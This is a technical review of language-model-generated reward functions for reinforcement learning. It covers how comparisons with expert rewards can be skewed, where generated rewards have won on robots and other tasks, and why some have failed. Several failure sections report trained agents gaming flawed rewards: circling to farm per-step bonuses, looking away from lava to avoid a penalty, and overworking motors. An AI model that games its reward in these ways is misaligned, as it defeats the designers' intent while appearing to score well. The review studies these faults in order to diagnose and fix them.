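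### Learning settings tuned for the expert

The training conditions favour the expert rewards. Eureka's comparison used PPO to train policies on every final reward, with learning settings that the benchmarks' developers had tuned to make the expert rewards work well. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is why training was less smooth with Eureka's rewards. Booth and colleagues' finding that rewards overfit the learning algorithm makes this disadvantage plausible.

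The size of this handicap is harder to judge, but it probably depends on which components a reward contains. Dierkes and colleagues studied the link between rewards and learning settings in a task where a probe has to land quickly and safely. They paired 100 values of a reward weight with 100 values of a learning setting and averaged ten training runs for each pair. The best weight on distance changed a lot with the learning settings, while the best weight on tilting barely changed.

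The benchmark's developers tuned the training settings to the human-engineered reward, which gives that reward an advantage. Eureka's search offsets some of this advantage because it trains every candidate reward under the same settings and keeps only those that do well.

Tuned settings may also be far from the best ones. In the humanoid table, changing only the learning settings raised SAC's score by 49% under the shipped reward. If only one side of a comparison received that kind of tuning, its effect could easily exceed the difference between the rewards. The fairest solution is to tune the settings separately for each final reward with the same budget. An alternative that takes less compute is to use settings that nobody tuned for either side, such as the software library's defaults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used those defaults on Meta-World and MuJoCo.

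Other parts of the training can favour the expert in the same way. Field and colleagues kept the human-designed series of targets. They also left unchanged the competing system's later steps for turning a simulated policy into one for the real hand. They selected rewards after 150 million simulation steps, although the final policies trained for 8 billion, so the search would probably have rejected a reward that led to slow early learning but a good final policy.

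Policies can receive different amounts of training even when the total budget is the same. In BIRD's comparison, most methods trained each policy from scratch, while RDA and the two versions of the simple recipe started each candidate from the best policy so far. With a million steps per round, a policy in the fifth round could build on up to four million earlier steps. As with ROSKA, comparing the rewards themselves would require training new policies from scratch with the final rewards.

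### How the score can exaggerate a win

The human-normalised score puts tasks with different units on one scale:

score = (Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Each word stands for the F of policies trained on that reward. Suppose F is 2 for the sparse reward, 8 for the generated reward and 5 for the expert reward. The score is then (8 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 2, so the generated reward improved on the sparse one by twice as much as the expert reward did.

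If the expert reward instead gets only 2.1, the generated reward's policy is exactly as good as before, but its score is 6/0.1 = 60. The score is also very sensitive to noise. If the expert's true value were 2.05, the score would be 120, and if it were 2.15, the score would be 40. A tiny gap is also why one of Eureka's rewards scored 11.98 on the cabinet task, the task that dominated the later methods' averages.

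For this reason Ma and colleagues limit each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, so the 60 and the 11.98 both become 3. Their figure of a 52% improvement comes from the average over all 29 tasks and corresponds to a mean score of 1.52. The upper limit lowers the model's average here. If the 11.98 is the cabinet's final score, leaving it unclipped would add 31 percentage points to the average gain. The lower limit raises the model's average, because a reward that does much worse than the sparse one counts as 0 instead of a negative number.

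Even with clipping, 52% is not a typical gain. The average would be about the same if seven or eight tasks scored the limit of 3 and the rest exactly matched the expert. Scores on a two-handed task can easily reach the limit when the expert reward does badly. For example, if the expert reward succeeds 11% of the time and the sparse reward never does, any success rate above 33% scores 3.

The formula also fails if the expert reward does worse than the sparse one. With Sparse at 5 and Human at 3, the expert's normalized score is −1 instead of 1. A generated reward that reaches 4 beats the expert but gets a normalized score of −0.5, and clipping sets both scores to 0, which hides the generated reward's advantage.

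Counting wins avoids these distortions, but it ignores the size of each win and requires a rule for ties. Eureka's abstract reports that it outperforms experts on 83% of tasks. This matches the 24 of 29 tasks that its results section describes as above or on par with the human level, so the count seems to include ties. Each task's raw score, shown beside the expert and sparse-reward results, is more informative than either summary.

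### Rebuilt baselines

A comparison with another automated method depends on how carefully researchers reimplement that method. Eureka's version of Language to Rewards benefited from terms copied from the expert rewards, but equal weights and the use of a learning algorithm instead of the original planner put it at a disadvantage.

It also had a smaller search. Ma and colleagues generated 16 rewards for it in each of five runs, 80 in total, and did not revise them. To check whether this explained the result, they compared the two methods after Eureka's first round, when both had tried the same number of rewards. Eureka was already ahead, so the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, but the equal weights or the change of setting could be.

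Researchers also know their own method much better than the one they are reimplementing. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a new algorithm that seems far better than an older one on a landing task, until someone retunes the older one for that task. The guide recommends putting extra work into the baselines, even if that gives them a small advantage.

A baseline can change between papers even when its name stays the same. Eureka's experiments used the IsaacGym simulator, which is now obsolete. When Cardenoso and Caarls tested LEARN-Opt, they used NVIDIA's version of Eureka for the newer Isaac Lab, with a small OpenAI model instead of GPT-4. They also took the expert rewards from Isaac Lab. Their results can be compared with one another, but a gap between their Eureka scores and the original ones could come from the simulator, the language model or the expert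 rewards.

### Rewards the model may have seen

A model that recalls a published reward instead of designing one also has an unfair advantage. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of methods that break tasks into smaller skills, considers it reasonable that language models can write variations on rewards for simulated robots, because such code is on the internet.

Ma and colleagues relied partly on the dates of their benchmarks, but they recognised that people had used similar robot tasks for years, so Eureka's rewards might be familiar ones with cosmetic changes. This was one reason they correlated the generated rewards with the expert ones. The correlations were mostly weak, which is evidence against simple copying. They don't rule out borrowing the choice of variables, and changing the weights or adding an exponential can lower a correlation considerably.

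The correlations were higher on simpler and more common tasks. Ma and colleagues argue that human rewards are closer to optimal on easy tasks, which leaves less room for rewards that differ from them. Memorization would produce the same pattern, since common tasks are the most likely to appear in a model's training data. An easy task may also have only one obvious reward. The correlations alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

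The tactile hand provides somewhat stronger evidence against copying. The human reward uses 66 variables, while the best reward from each of the five models Field and colleagues tested uses 5 to 12. These rewards correlate with the human reward at 0.30 to 0.47. A model could still have learned from the published reward which few variables matter most, but it clearly wasn't reproducing the code.

The problem has grown since GPT-4, because the Eureka paper prints several of its successful rewards and says the rest will be released. A newer model tested on the same 29 tasks may therefore have seen both the expert reward and a generated reward that beat it. This also affects comparisons between search methods, because search can add little when the model already remembers a good reward. Disguising a task can show how much recall contributes, but only if the same search is also run on the original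 version.

### A checklist

The following steps apply to running a comparison, and a reader can use them to check a published one.

1. Count the policies that each side trained, including failed searches and any known trials by the expert. Decide whether the claim concerns cost or design skill.
2. Give the shipped reward a search over its own weights with the same number of trainings.
3. Train new policies on both final rewards with new seeds, from scratch and for the same number of steps. Don't use these scores to choose between rewards.
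4. Repeat the whole search several times and report the average result as well as the best.
5. Tune the learning settings for both rewards with equal budgets, or use settings tuned for neither.
6. Choose which saved policy to score without looking at F, for example by taking the last one.
7. List the raw generated, expert and sparse scores for every task before giving a normalised average. State any clipping and count ties separately.
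8. For each rebuilt baseline, state its version, language model, number of attempts and any expert code it contains.
9. Compare the end date of the model's training data with the dates when the task, its expert reward and any generated rewards became public. Include at least one new or disguised task.

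## Where generated rewards have matched or beaten human ones

Generated rewards have beaten human ones most clearly on simulated robots, where researchers can train dozens of policies on a task and score each one automatically. They have also won in a few cases on real robots, while outside robotics the two perform more similarly. These studies nearly always used a single published reward as the human baseline, so we can't tell whether an engineer with the same number of attempts would have done as well.

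### Simulated robots

Eureka (Ma et al., October 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward code. The generated rewards matched or beat the human-written rewards shipped with the benchmarks on 24 of 29 tasks (83%). Those 24 were all nine IsaacGym tasks, which range from balancing a pole to turning an object in one hand, and 15 of 20 two-handed tasks. Eureka also beat the official reward for the MuJoCo humanoid.

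Some of the 24 are probably ties in which both rewards scored zero. In one two-handed task, each hand has to throw an object and catch the other hand's, and neither Eureka's reward nor the human one produced a policy that could do it. Sarukkai and colleagues, who list Eureka's success rate on every two-handed task, also report zeros for pressing a pair of switches and for one of the door tasks, where Eureka's reward could at best have tied with the human one.

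The original Eureka used the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date. Two 2026 studies re-ran Eureka with other models as a baseline for their own methods, using 80 candidate rewards per task instead of the original 400. The table compares the human reward with Eureka's in each study.

| Task and measure | Human (Gao and colleagues) | Eureka, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka, GPT-4o | Human (Chang and colleagues) | Eureka, Qwen3-Max |
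|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: speed | 6.75 | 4.87 | 5.77 | 6.33 | 6.59 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.89 | 3.29 | 5.44 | | |
| Anymal (robot dog): velocity error, lower is better | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target, lower is better | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.091 | 0.042 |
| AllegroHand: targets reached in a row | 11.4 | 13.9 | 22.6 | 11.4 | 19.2 |
| ShadowHand: targets reached in a row | 8.6 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
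| Cabinet: success | 11% | 1% | 52% | 12% | 38% |

Eureka beat the human reward on three of seven tasks with GPT-4o-mini, five of seven with GPT-4o and four of six with Qwen3-Max. It won with all three models only on the quadcopter and the AllegroHand. Its original wins on every task seem to have required a good model, an extensive search or some luck. Using a very small model, Cardenoso and Caarls found that Eureka's average run did worse than the expert reward on all five of their tasks.

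Methods with better search, though, have again beaten the human rewards on every task tested. RF-Agent with GPT-4o had a higher mean than the human reward on all seven of its tasks, and R2E with Qwen3-Max did so on all six of its own. R2E also had the highest mean on each of eight two-handed tasks, where the human rewards were among those compared. That result dates from October 2026, so the claim that automated design can beat these benchmarks' human rewards has held up better than Eureka itself.

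### Pen spinning

Ma and colleagues also tried pen spinning, a task for which no benchmark had a reward. They took a simulated five-fingered hand that usually turns a cube and replaced the cube with a pen, without changing the physics. The policy receives a target orientation and, once the pen reaches it, the next one. A spinning pattern is a fixed list of these targets, called waypoints. Reaching all of them in order completes one cycle, and the list then repeats until the run ends.

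Training had two stages, both with the same Eureka reward. The first used random orientations as targets, and the second continued training the same policy with the waypoints as targets. The final policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither the first-stage policy alone nor a policy trained from scratch on the waypoints completed a single cycle.

Training on an easier task before a harder one is known as a curriculum. It was probably necessary here because each waypoint appears only after the hand has reached the previous one, so a hand that drops the pen early rarely practises beyond the first waypoint or two. Random targets give it practice at moving the pen between many different orientations.

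Small improvements in that basic skill also compound over a cycle. If a cycle had eight waypoints and the hand reached each one half the time, it would complete 0.4% of its cycles. At 95% per waypoint, it would complete 66%. The second stage probably matters because in a fast spin the fingers must end each move in a position to start the next, and random targets don't specifically train that.

Ma and colleagues present pen spinning as something manual reward engineering could not previously achieve. The natural comparison would have been to train with the human reward for turning the cube in the same two stages, but they didn't do this. People also split the task up and chose the waypoints. Pen spinning is an impressive demonstration of a generated reward, but it doesn't show that the reward is better than a human one.

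### Robot arms and two-handed tasks

Eureka found its rewards through long searches. A month earlier, in September 2023, Xie and colleagues had come close to expert rewards without a search. They used reward code written by GPT-4 to train policies for 17 robot-arm tasks, with learning settings tuned for the expert rewards. On 13 tasks, these policies learned about as fast and succeeded about as often as policies trained with the expert rewards, or did better.

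Four of the 13 improved on the human-engineered rewards. The generated rewards led to higher success rates at picking up a cube and opening a drawer, and to faster learning at opening a cabinet door and pressing a handle. In some versions the prompt included an expert reward for a different task.

Results with newer models are mixed on this kind of task. Eureka with GPT-5 beat the expert rewards on the tabletop tasks in *RDA*, but expert rewards beat GPT-5.5's stepwise code in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The difference could be largely because Eureka selected its rewards by a success measure, while GPT-5.5 worked without the success conditions.

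Sarukkai and colleagues reported in October 2024 that policies trained with ProgressCounts, using GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 59% success on the same 20 two-handed tasks as Eureka. That was 4 percentage points above Eureka and 13 above the human rewards, and the policies matched or beat the human rewards on 17 tasks. ProgressCounts trained four policies per task, while Eureka trained 80 and reached the human average only after 48.

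This is where the claim of 20 times fewer reward samples comes from. The saving in simulation may be smaller, at a factor of five, since Sarukkai and colleagues at one point put Eureka's total at two billion steps per task and ProgressCounts used 400 million.

The two methods also do well on different tasks. ProgressCounts removed a bottle cap in 94% of attempts, compared with 32% for Eureka, but it lifted a pot in 22%, compared with 70% for Eureka. The four-point difference between their averages is therefore little help in choosing one for a new task.

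It is also unclear how much of the lead over the human rewards comes from what the language model wrote. When the researchers added up the model's progress measures and used the sum as an ordinary reward, success averaged 45%, about level with the human rewards. The bonus for visiting rare states supplied the rest, and nobody gave the human rewards such a bonus. (The 45% comes from a single training run per task.)

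### Real robots

A policy that works in simulation often fails on hardware because real friction, masses and motors differ from the simulated ones. Engineers commonly address this with domain randomisation, varying these quantities during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of values. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to choose the ranges as well as write the reward.

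Eureka's usual search first finds a reward, with a request for safe, smooth and stable movement added to the prompt. The system then tests the resulting policy in simulators, changing one quantity at a time to find the limits within which the policy still works. GPT-4 picks 16 sets of ranges inside those limits, and the system trains policies on each set. The finished policies run on the robot with no further training.

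People supplied much of the setup around the reward: the simulator, the training code and its settings, the success measure, the pass mark for the altered simulators, the robot's controller and the safety instruction. In the main test, a small robot dog walked along a 5-metre track with a target speed of 2 m/s.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 | 4.17 |
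| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 sets | 1.83 | 5.00 |

Ma and colleagues report that DrEureka's policies were 34% faster than the human design across several surfaces. Their results suggest that the reward accounts for little of this gain. With the human-designed randomisation, the generated reward produced a speed of 1.35 m/s and the human reward 1.32 m/s, a difference well within the variation between trials. Most of the gain appeared only when GPT-4 also chose the randomisation ranges. The human baseline also had a harder task, because its policy had learned to walk at many speeds and the generated ones needed to learn only one.

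The safety instruction made a much bigger difference. The second and third rows both exclude randomisation, yet one robot couldn't walk and the other nearly matched the human design. Without the instruction, a search can raise its simulated score by overworking the motors, which the score doesn't penalise. Each row uses only one generated reward, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

A second test had a low-cost robot hand rotate a cube for 20 seconds. The human design made about half a turn and never dropped the cube. DrEureka's policies averaged three quarters of a turn but only 16 seconds before dropping the cube or reaching the time limit. The best policy made one and a half turns without a drop, but the researchers identified it by trying all 16 sets on the real hand.

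The robot dog also learned to walk on a yoga ball, a task with no human-designed reward to compare against. It stayed up for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, where a strap supported it, and for over four minutes outdoors.

*Text2Touch* compares rewards more cleanly, because Field and colleagues changed only the reward in the best published system for the task. In that system, a policy first learns in simulation with full information, such as the object's position. A second policy, which controls the real hand, then learns to imitate the first using only touch and joint readings.

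The 2025 study tested three generated rewards with ten household objects, three rotation axes, and the palm facing up or down.

| Reward writer | Full rotations, simulation | Full rotations, real hand | Seconds before ending, real hand (maximum 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.92 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

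(The simulation column shows the best of five training runs with full information.)

All three generated rewards beat a carefully tuned human reward on the real hand, with DeepSeek-R1's ahead by 38%. Nearly all of that lead came from two of the six combinations of axis and palm direction. The human reward was slightly ahead in two others.

The policy trained with the human reward held the object longest in simulation but for the shortest time on the real hand. Field and colleagues suggest that the generated rewards produced faster policies that reacted to tiny changes in contact. They think this sensitivity sometimes caused drops in simulation, where contact is rigid and abrupt, whereas the real hand's soft sensors give earlier warning of a slip. They didn't test this explanation. DeepSeek-R1's reward scored lowest of the three in simulation and highest on the real hand, so picking one reward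 by simulation score would have missed it.

As early as 2023, Xie and colleagues used policies to make a real robot arm pick up and stack cubes, but this demonstration did not include a comparison with the expert reward.

### Satellites and racing cars

Satellites in low orbit relay data to one another, and each must choose which neighbour to send a packet to. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to write rewards for this decision in a simulation of 140 satellites. Its system, LARGE, trains the satellites on a reward, measures the network's performance and asks the model to revise the reward. The human reward used for comparison came with the simulator.

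To limit computation, the researchers trained a policy with each candidate reward for only 0.2 seconds of simulated traffic, or about 70,000 decisions. The search ended after three rounds, when a policy trained with a candidate reward delivered more data per second than one trained with the human reward. They then trained new policies for a full second and tested them, without further learning, for 12 seconds while the satellites moved. The table gives averages over ten runs.

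| Reward | Data delivered (Mbps) | Delay (ms) | Path length relative to shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,452 | 85.7 | 1.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 | 85.1 | 1.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,324 | 88.4 | 1.57 |

The human reward outperformed Claude's by 3% and GPT-5.4's by 9% on the main measure. The 3% gap is well within the run-to-run variation of about 130 Mbps, so Claude's reward roughly tied with the human one. The agent trained with GPT-5.4's reward delivered the most data at most checkpoints during training but the least in the final test, so beating the human reward in a brief trial was a poor guide to performance once the satellites had moved.

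In the racing game Gran Turismo, the human-designed reward was also hard to beat, since only three of Michel Ma and colleagues' ten agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy.

### What the successes have in common

These wins all relied on a fast simulator. A policy that needs 100 million steps would take 58 days on one real robot acting 20 times a second, and a search over 80 policies would take almost 13 years. Eureka ran such searches in under a day. But the speed helps more with searching for better rewards than with writing them. Xie and colleagues matched expert rewards on most of their tasks without using search to improve the generated code. The simulator doesn't have to be especially accurate either, since the one used for the yoga ball couldn't properly model a soft, bouncy surface.

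The rewards also had access to variables that track progress, such as an object's distance from its goal. An experiment by Sarukkai and colleagues suggests that having these variables isn't enough. For a task in which one hand throws an object to the other, the model normally measured progress by this distance, and policies succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers removed the small library of distance functions from the prompt, the model still used the distance but averaged it with the object's speed, as a sign of a soft catch, and success fell to zero.

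Real robots also fit this pattern, even though neither of the real hands could sense the object's position. The reward is needed only during training, when the simulator provides the position of every object. The finished policy can work from touch and joint angles alone. This is a large part of why a method that depends on simulator variables can produce policies for hardware.

Most of the tasks are short as well, with runs of 20 or 30 seconds, but the number of different steps that must succeed in sequence seems to matter more than duration. The robot dog balanced on its ball for minutes because it was repeating one skill. Stacking cubes takes far less time, but the arm must reach, grasp, place and let go in that order, and GPT-4's first drafts couldn't do it reliably. With an expert example in the prompt and two rounds of comments from a person, success rose from zero to nearly 100%. Pen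 spinning also became learnable once the targets no longer had to come in a fixed order from the start.

Most of the wins also came on tasks where code can measure the outcome, and the searches used that measure to choose between candidate rewards. Writing a good reward doesn't always require such a measure. Xie and colleagues used a single draft of each reward to train a one-legged robot to do front and back flips and a four-legged one to wave a leg. They judged 100 rollouts of each behaviour by eye and counted 94% to 100% as successes.

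Optimizing a measure can also produce behavior that people like less. When Ma and colleagues replaced the training statistics with a person's comments on how the humanoid ran, the humanoid ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the faster version.

Some of the wins may be due to poor human rewards. Gao and colleagues split ten two-handed tasks by how well the human reward did. All the automated methods did well on tasks where it did badly, such as those with kettles and doors. But on some tasks where the human reward did well, such as stacking blocks and removing a bottle cap, Eureka with GPT-4o-mini failed to reach half the human success rate. Sorting tasks by the human score exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because bad luck in the human runs can put a task in the low-scoring group. RF-Agent, using the same small model, still matched or slightly beat the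 human rewards on the tasks where they did well. Poor human rewards also don't explain the result for the tactile hand, whose human reward was the best published at the time.

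## Where generated rewards have failed and how to find the cause

When a policy trained on a generated reward almost never succeeds, the function may reward the wrong behaviour, the policy may lack an observation it needs, or the learning algorithm may be unable to learn the task. The success rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause. In the cases below, researchers traced the failure to a likely cause and usually measured the effect of a fix.

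### Sparse tasks with ordered steps

An agent that has to find a key, unlock a door and then reach a goal will rarely do all three by acting at random, so it learns almost nothing from a sparse reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested generated rewards on nine small grid worlds, most of which involve this kind of task, and on four simulated robots. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write the rewards and PPO to train the policies, mostly with ten random seeds.

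Two faults recurred in rewards that the model wrote in a single attempt. The first was reward flooding, in which a small reward on every step adds up until it outweighs the reward for finishing. For example, one reward function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and finished the task only about 5% of the time. The second was misreading the interface, for instance by treating action 0 as a compass direction when it means "turn left". Less often, the model wrote bonuses too small to guide the agent.

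To repair a reward for a grid world, the system trains a policy on it for 500 episodes. It then gives the model the code, the success rate, the mean reward and any of these warnings that apply:

- Flooding: the mean reward is above 0.5 but success is below 20%.
- Weak shaping: the mean reward is below 0.1 and success is below 10%.
- Plateau: after more than 1,000 episodes, success is between 10% and 70% and has improved by less than 5 points.

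The plateau warning can't appear in a 500-episode trial. After up to three revisions, a new policy trains on the final reward for 3,000 episodes. The table gives average success over the last 100 episodes. (The robot arms had shorter trials, and Reacher trained for only 1,000 episodes.)

| Task | What the agent must do | No shaping | First draft | After repair | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
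| LavaGap | Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey 5×5 | Key, door, goal | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | The same in a larger room | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| UnlockPickup | Key, door, box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| KeyCorridor | Three subgoals along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | Ball, key, door, box | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
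| FourRooms | Find a goal across four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | Cross six rooms | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ObstructedMaze | Hidden key, blocked path | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Reacher | Touch a target, two-joint arm | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | Touch a target, seven-joint arm | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

Repair made a large difference on DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor but a much smaller one on most other tasks. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the shaping itself was the problem, since the sparse reward alone did better than every shaped reward, including the human-engineered one.

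In one DoorKey 8×8 search, the model's first draft of the reward gave 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. The agent trained with this draft reached 29% success in its trial. The model then repaired the reward by dropping the holding bonus and rewarding the agent for getting further across the room than before, which raised success to 67%. Larger one-time bonuses raised it to 78%. The final version removed the rewards for exploring and penalised going 60 steps without progress, and its policy reached 99%.

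By the thresholds above, none of the three warnings applies to a draft with 29% success, so something else must have led to the first repair. It was most likely the prompt's short list of common mistakes, which begins with an instruction not to add per-step bonuses. When Wang and colleagues kept this list but removed the warnings, success was 87.6% on DoorKey 8×8 and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. When they removed both and sent only the numbers, success was 68.6% and 11.5%.

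Much of the benefit may therefore be available before any training. In a stricter test, the prompt for the first draft also included a list of common mistakes and a complete description of the interface.

| Model | DoorKey 8×8, first draft | DoorKey 8×8, after repair | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
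| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

The interface errors disappeared, but none of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With Haiku, a plain search did at least as well with the same number of calls and episodes. The search generated two drafts, kept the better one and revised it twice without warnings, reaching 98.4% and 61.7%.

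The warnings can also do harm. The running robots had no success signal, so their recorded success was always zero, while their reward was about 2,000. This triggered the flooding warning in every round, and the model responded by removing useful reward components. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with a check on whether the return was rising or falling. The change ended the false alarms, but the repaired rewards still did no better than the first drafts.

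### Long tasks with several stages

A model that writes one reward for a long task has to balance every stage against the others. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o first split the task into subtasks. For moving an object to a goal, these are "move to object", "grasp object", "move to goal" and "release object". GPT-4o then wrote one function that identifies the current subtask from the state, and another, Φ, that measures progress. Φ is the number of finished subtasks plus the completed fraction of the current one, so an arm halfway through its second subtask has a progress of 1.5.

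The reward is potential-based shaping with progress as the potential, plus a bonus b when the task succeeds:

r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + b · success(s′)

The policy also receives the name of the current subtask, encoded as a list of numbers.

On ten MetaWorld and five ManiSkill tasks, the researchers compared the progress reward with whole-task rewards from Text2Reward, the expert reward, and a reward for finishing each subtask. The progress reward did best on nearly every task. Policies trained with it succeeded almost 100% of the time at picking an object out of a hole and at standing a peg upright, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. When policies weren't given the subtask names, they learned more slowly but still did better than with the whole-task rewards, so the extra input doesn't explain the whole gain.

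Using Φ directly as the reward worked badly. Reward per episode kept rising, but success rose and then fell. A possible reason can be found in the printed progress function for a pick-and-place task. If the arm has carried the object 20 cm and holds it 7 cm from the goal, just short of success, its progress is about 2.65, but the code sets progress to 1 once the object arrives. Used directly as the reward, this function gives a higher reward for stopping short than for finishing. If it is used as a potential instead, it penalizes the arm by about 1.65 only once, and a large enough success bonus makes up for that.

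The same function measures grasping by the hand's height instead of the object's, so raising an empty hand counts as progress. Potential-based shaping tolerates such mistakes fairly well because the arm can't keep collecting reward for holding its hand up.

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system for the game Minecraft, shows how repairing one fault in a reward can create another. GPT-4 wrote the rewards, and the agent started with a policy that had learned basic play by imitation. In a search for underground diamonds, an early version rewarded the agent for moving, so it moved back and forth. GPT-4 examined the last 32 steps of ten failed runs, and the revised reward favoured places the agent had not visited. The agent then kept dying in lava, so the next revision penalised having lava in view. The agent looked up or down so that the lava was out of sight, and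 stopped exploring. A further revision discouraged this, and the agent learned to turn away from lava and carry on.

The finished reward led to a diamond in 45.2% of runs, compared with 38.9% for the imitation policy and 0.5% for training with a sparse reward. Training the imitation policy on a reward that GPT-4 wrote without review or revision made it slightly worse, lowering its success rate to 35.1%. The finished reward produced a much larger gain in finding a tree on a plain, where success rose from 2.5% to 73.4%.

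A second GPT-4 prompt reviewed the code before training. Li and colleagues give the example of a penalty for "magma" in a game that calls the block "lava". The code would run without error, but the penalty would never apply. They also fixed the size of every reward, at 1 for final outcomes and 0.1 for progress, and let GPT-4 choose only the sign. This prevents badly chosen weights but not flooding by progress rewards, because ten of them add up to as much as the reward for success. 32 steps are also too few to reveal slow failures, such as circling a lava pool.

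### Rewards that the template cannot express

Sometimes the model has no way to write the reward it needs. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt the template method Language to Rewards for comparison with Eureka, GPT-4 wrote a reward of only three lines for the running humanoid. The first line asks for a torso height of 1.1, the second for a speed of 3.6, and the third for an angle of zero between the robot and its target. This reward scored 0.0 on the human-normalised scale, no better than the sparse reward. As a formula, it is

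r = −|h − 1.1| − |v − 3.6| − |θ|

where h is the height of the torso, v its horizontal speed and θ its angle to the target. Every term is zero at best, so the robot loses reward on each step until it runs at exactly the right speed. A robot that stands still, upright and facing the target, loses 3.6 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that adds up to −360 over a long run. If a fall ends the run, as it does in the standard task, a robot that topples over after 20 steps loses only about 66, plus a little for the drop in height. Staying upright is the better choice only for a robot that can already run at nearly 3 m/s.

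A bonus of 4 for every step without a fall would remove this incentive, and the expert reward includes a bonus of 2. But the template had no such term, so GPT-4 couldn't add one. The fixed target speed is also wrong for a task where the robot should run as fast as possible, because running faster than 3.6 m/s reduces the reward.

In this kind of failure, every reward from the template fails in the same way, whatever numbers the model fills in. Letting the model write free-form code fixed the problem in this case. With the same language model and training settings, Eureka's rewards beat the expert's on this task. The template did about as well as the other rewards on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, so a template that works on those tasks may still be inadequate for a complicated robot.

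### What the policy cannot sense

Hidden variables limit what a reward can measure, but the policy can also lack information it needs. If the policy can't observe where a randomly placed marker is, no reward can train it to reach the marker reliably.

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, search over observations and rewards together with a method called LIMEN. It looks for the pair that maximises

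E[F(A(φ, R))]

where φ is a function that turns the simulator's state into the policy's observations, and R, A and F are the reward, the training procedure and the success measure as before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes φ and R as Python functions. In each of 30 rounds, it revises an earlier pair, and the system trains policies with three seeds if the new code passes some quick checks. LIMEN stores the results in a grid sorted by the number of observations and the complexity of the reward code. This keeps simple designs available for revision alongside complicated ones.

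The tests covered three grid worlds and two robots. In the grid worlds, the standard observation is a 7×7 window around the agent. The medium task is to place a yellow pyramid next to a green square, and the hard task has more steps, spread over four rooms. With the standard observation, searching over rewards alone reached 19% on the medium task and 1% on the hard one. Searching over both rewards and observations reached 99% and 85%. In the medium task, the winning observations included the positions of both objects and the best free cell next to the square.

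The reward was the main obstacle when a robot arm had to follow a moving target. Searching over observations alone never succeeded, while searching over rewards alone reached a 70% success rate. Searching over both reached only 45%, which Jaswal and colleagues attribute to needlessly complicated observations. The joint search also had to cover more possibilities with the same 30 candidates, and its winner was chosen partly by luck, since its success rate was 67% during the search but fell to 45% afterward.

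Results on the hard grid task also varied widely. Two of five searches found designs with 76% and 69% success, and the other three never reached 10%. The 85% comes from retraining the best of these designs.

Changing the observations can also make the task easier. In the hard grid world, the agent receives the positions of objects in rooms it has not entered, and the robot arm receives the target's future positions. A real robot would need a way to get this information, so LIMEN's results don't show that its rewards are better than rewards written for the standard observations.

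Some tasks require finding missing information. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) includes one in which a robot arm has to press one button to uncover another. The system revises its rewards as exploration reveals new objects, and a VLM compares the resulting behaviour. In a test without these revisions, the rewards never led to success. When the researchers made everything in the grid worlds visible from the start, several competing reward writers improved, but training on the sparse reward did not necessarily become easier. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in writing a reward for objects the writer didn't yet know about.

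### Telling a bad reward from a weak learner

The most direct way to find out whether an algorithm can learn a task is to train it with a reward that is known to work. On DoorKey 8×8, the human reward reached 100%, so PPO could learn the task, and the first drafts averaged only 58% because of flaws in the rewards. On BlockedUnlockPickup, the human reward reached only 0.8%. The cause could be the algorithm, the training time or the human reward itself, so a low score on this task isn't evidence against the generated reward in particular. If no working reward exists, an easier version of the task can be used instead, such as one that starts with the cube already in the gripper.

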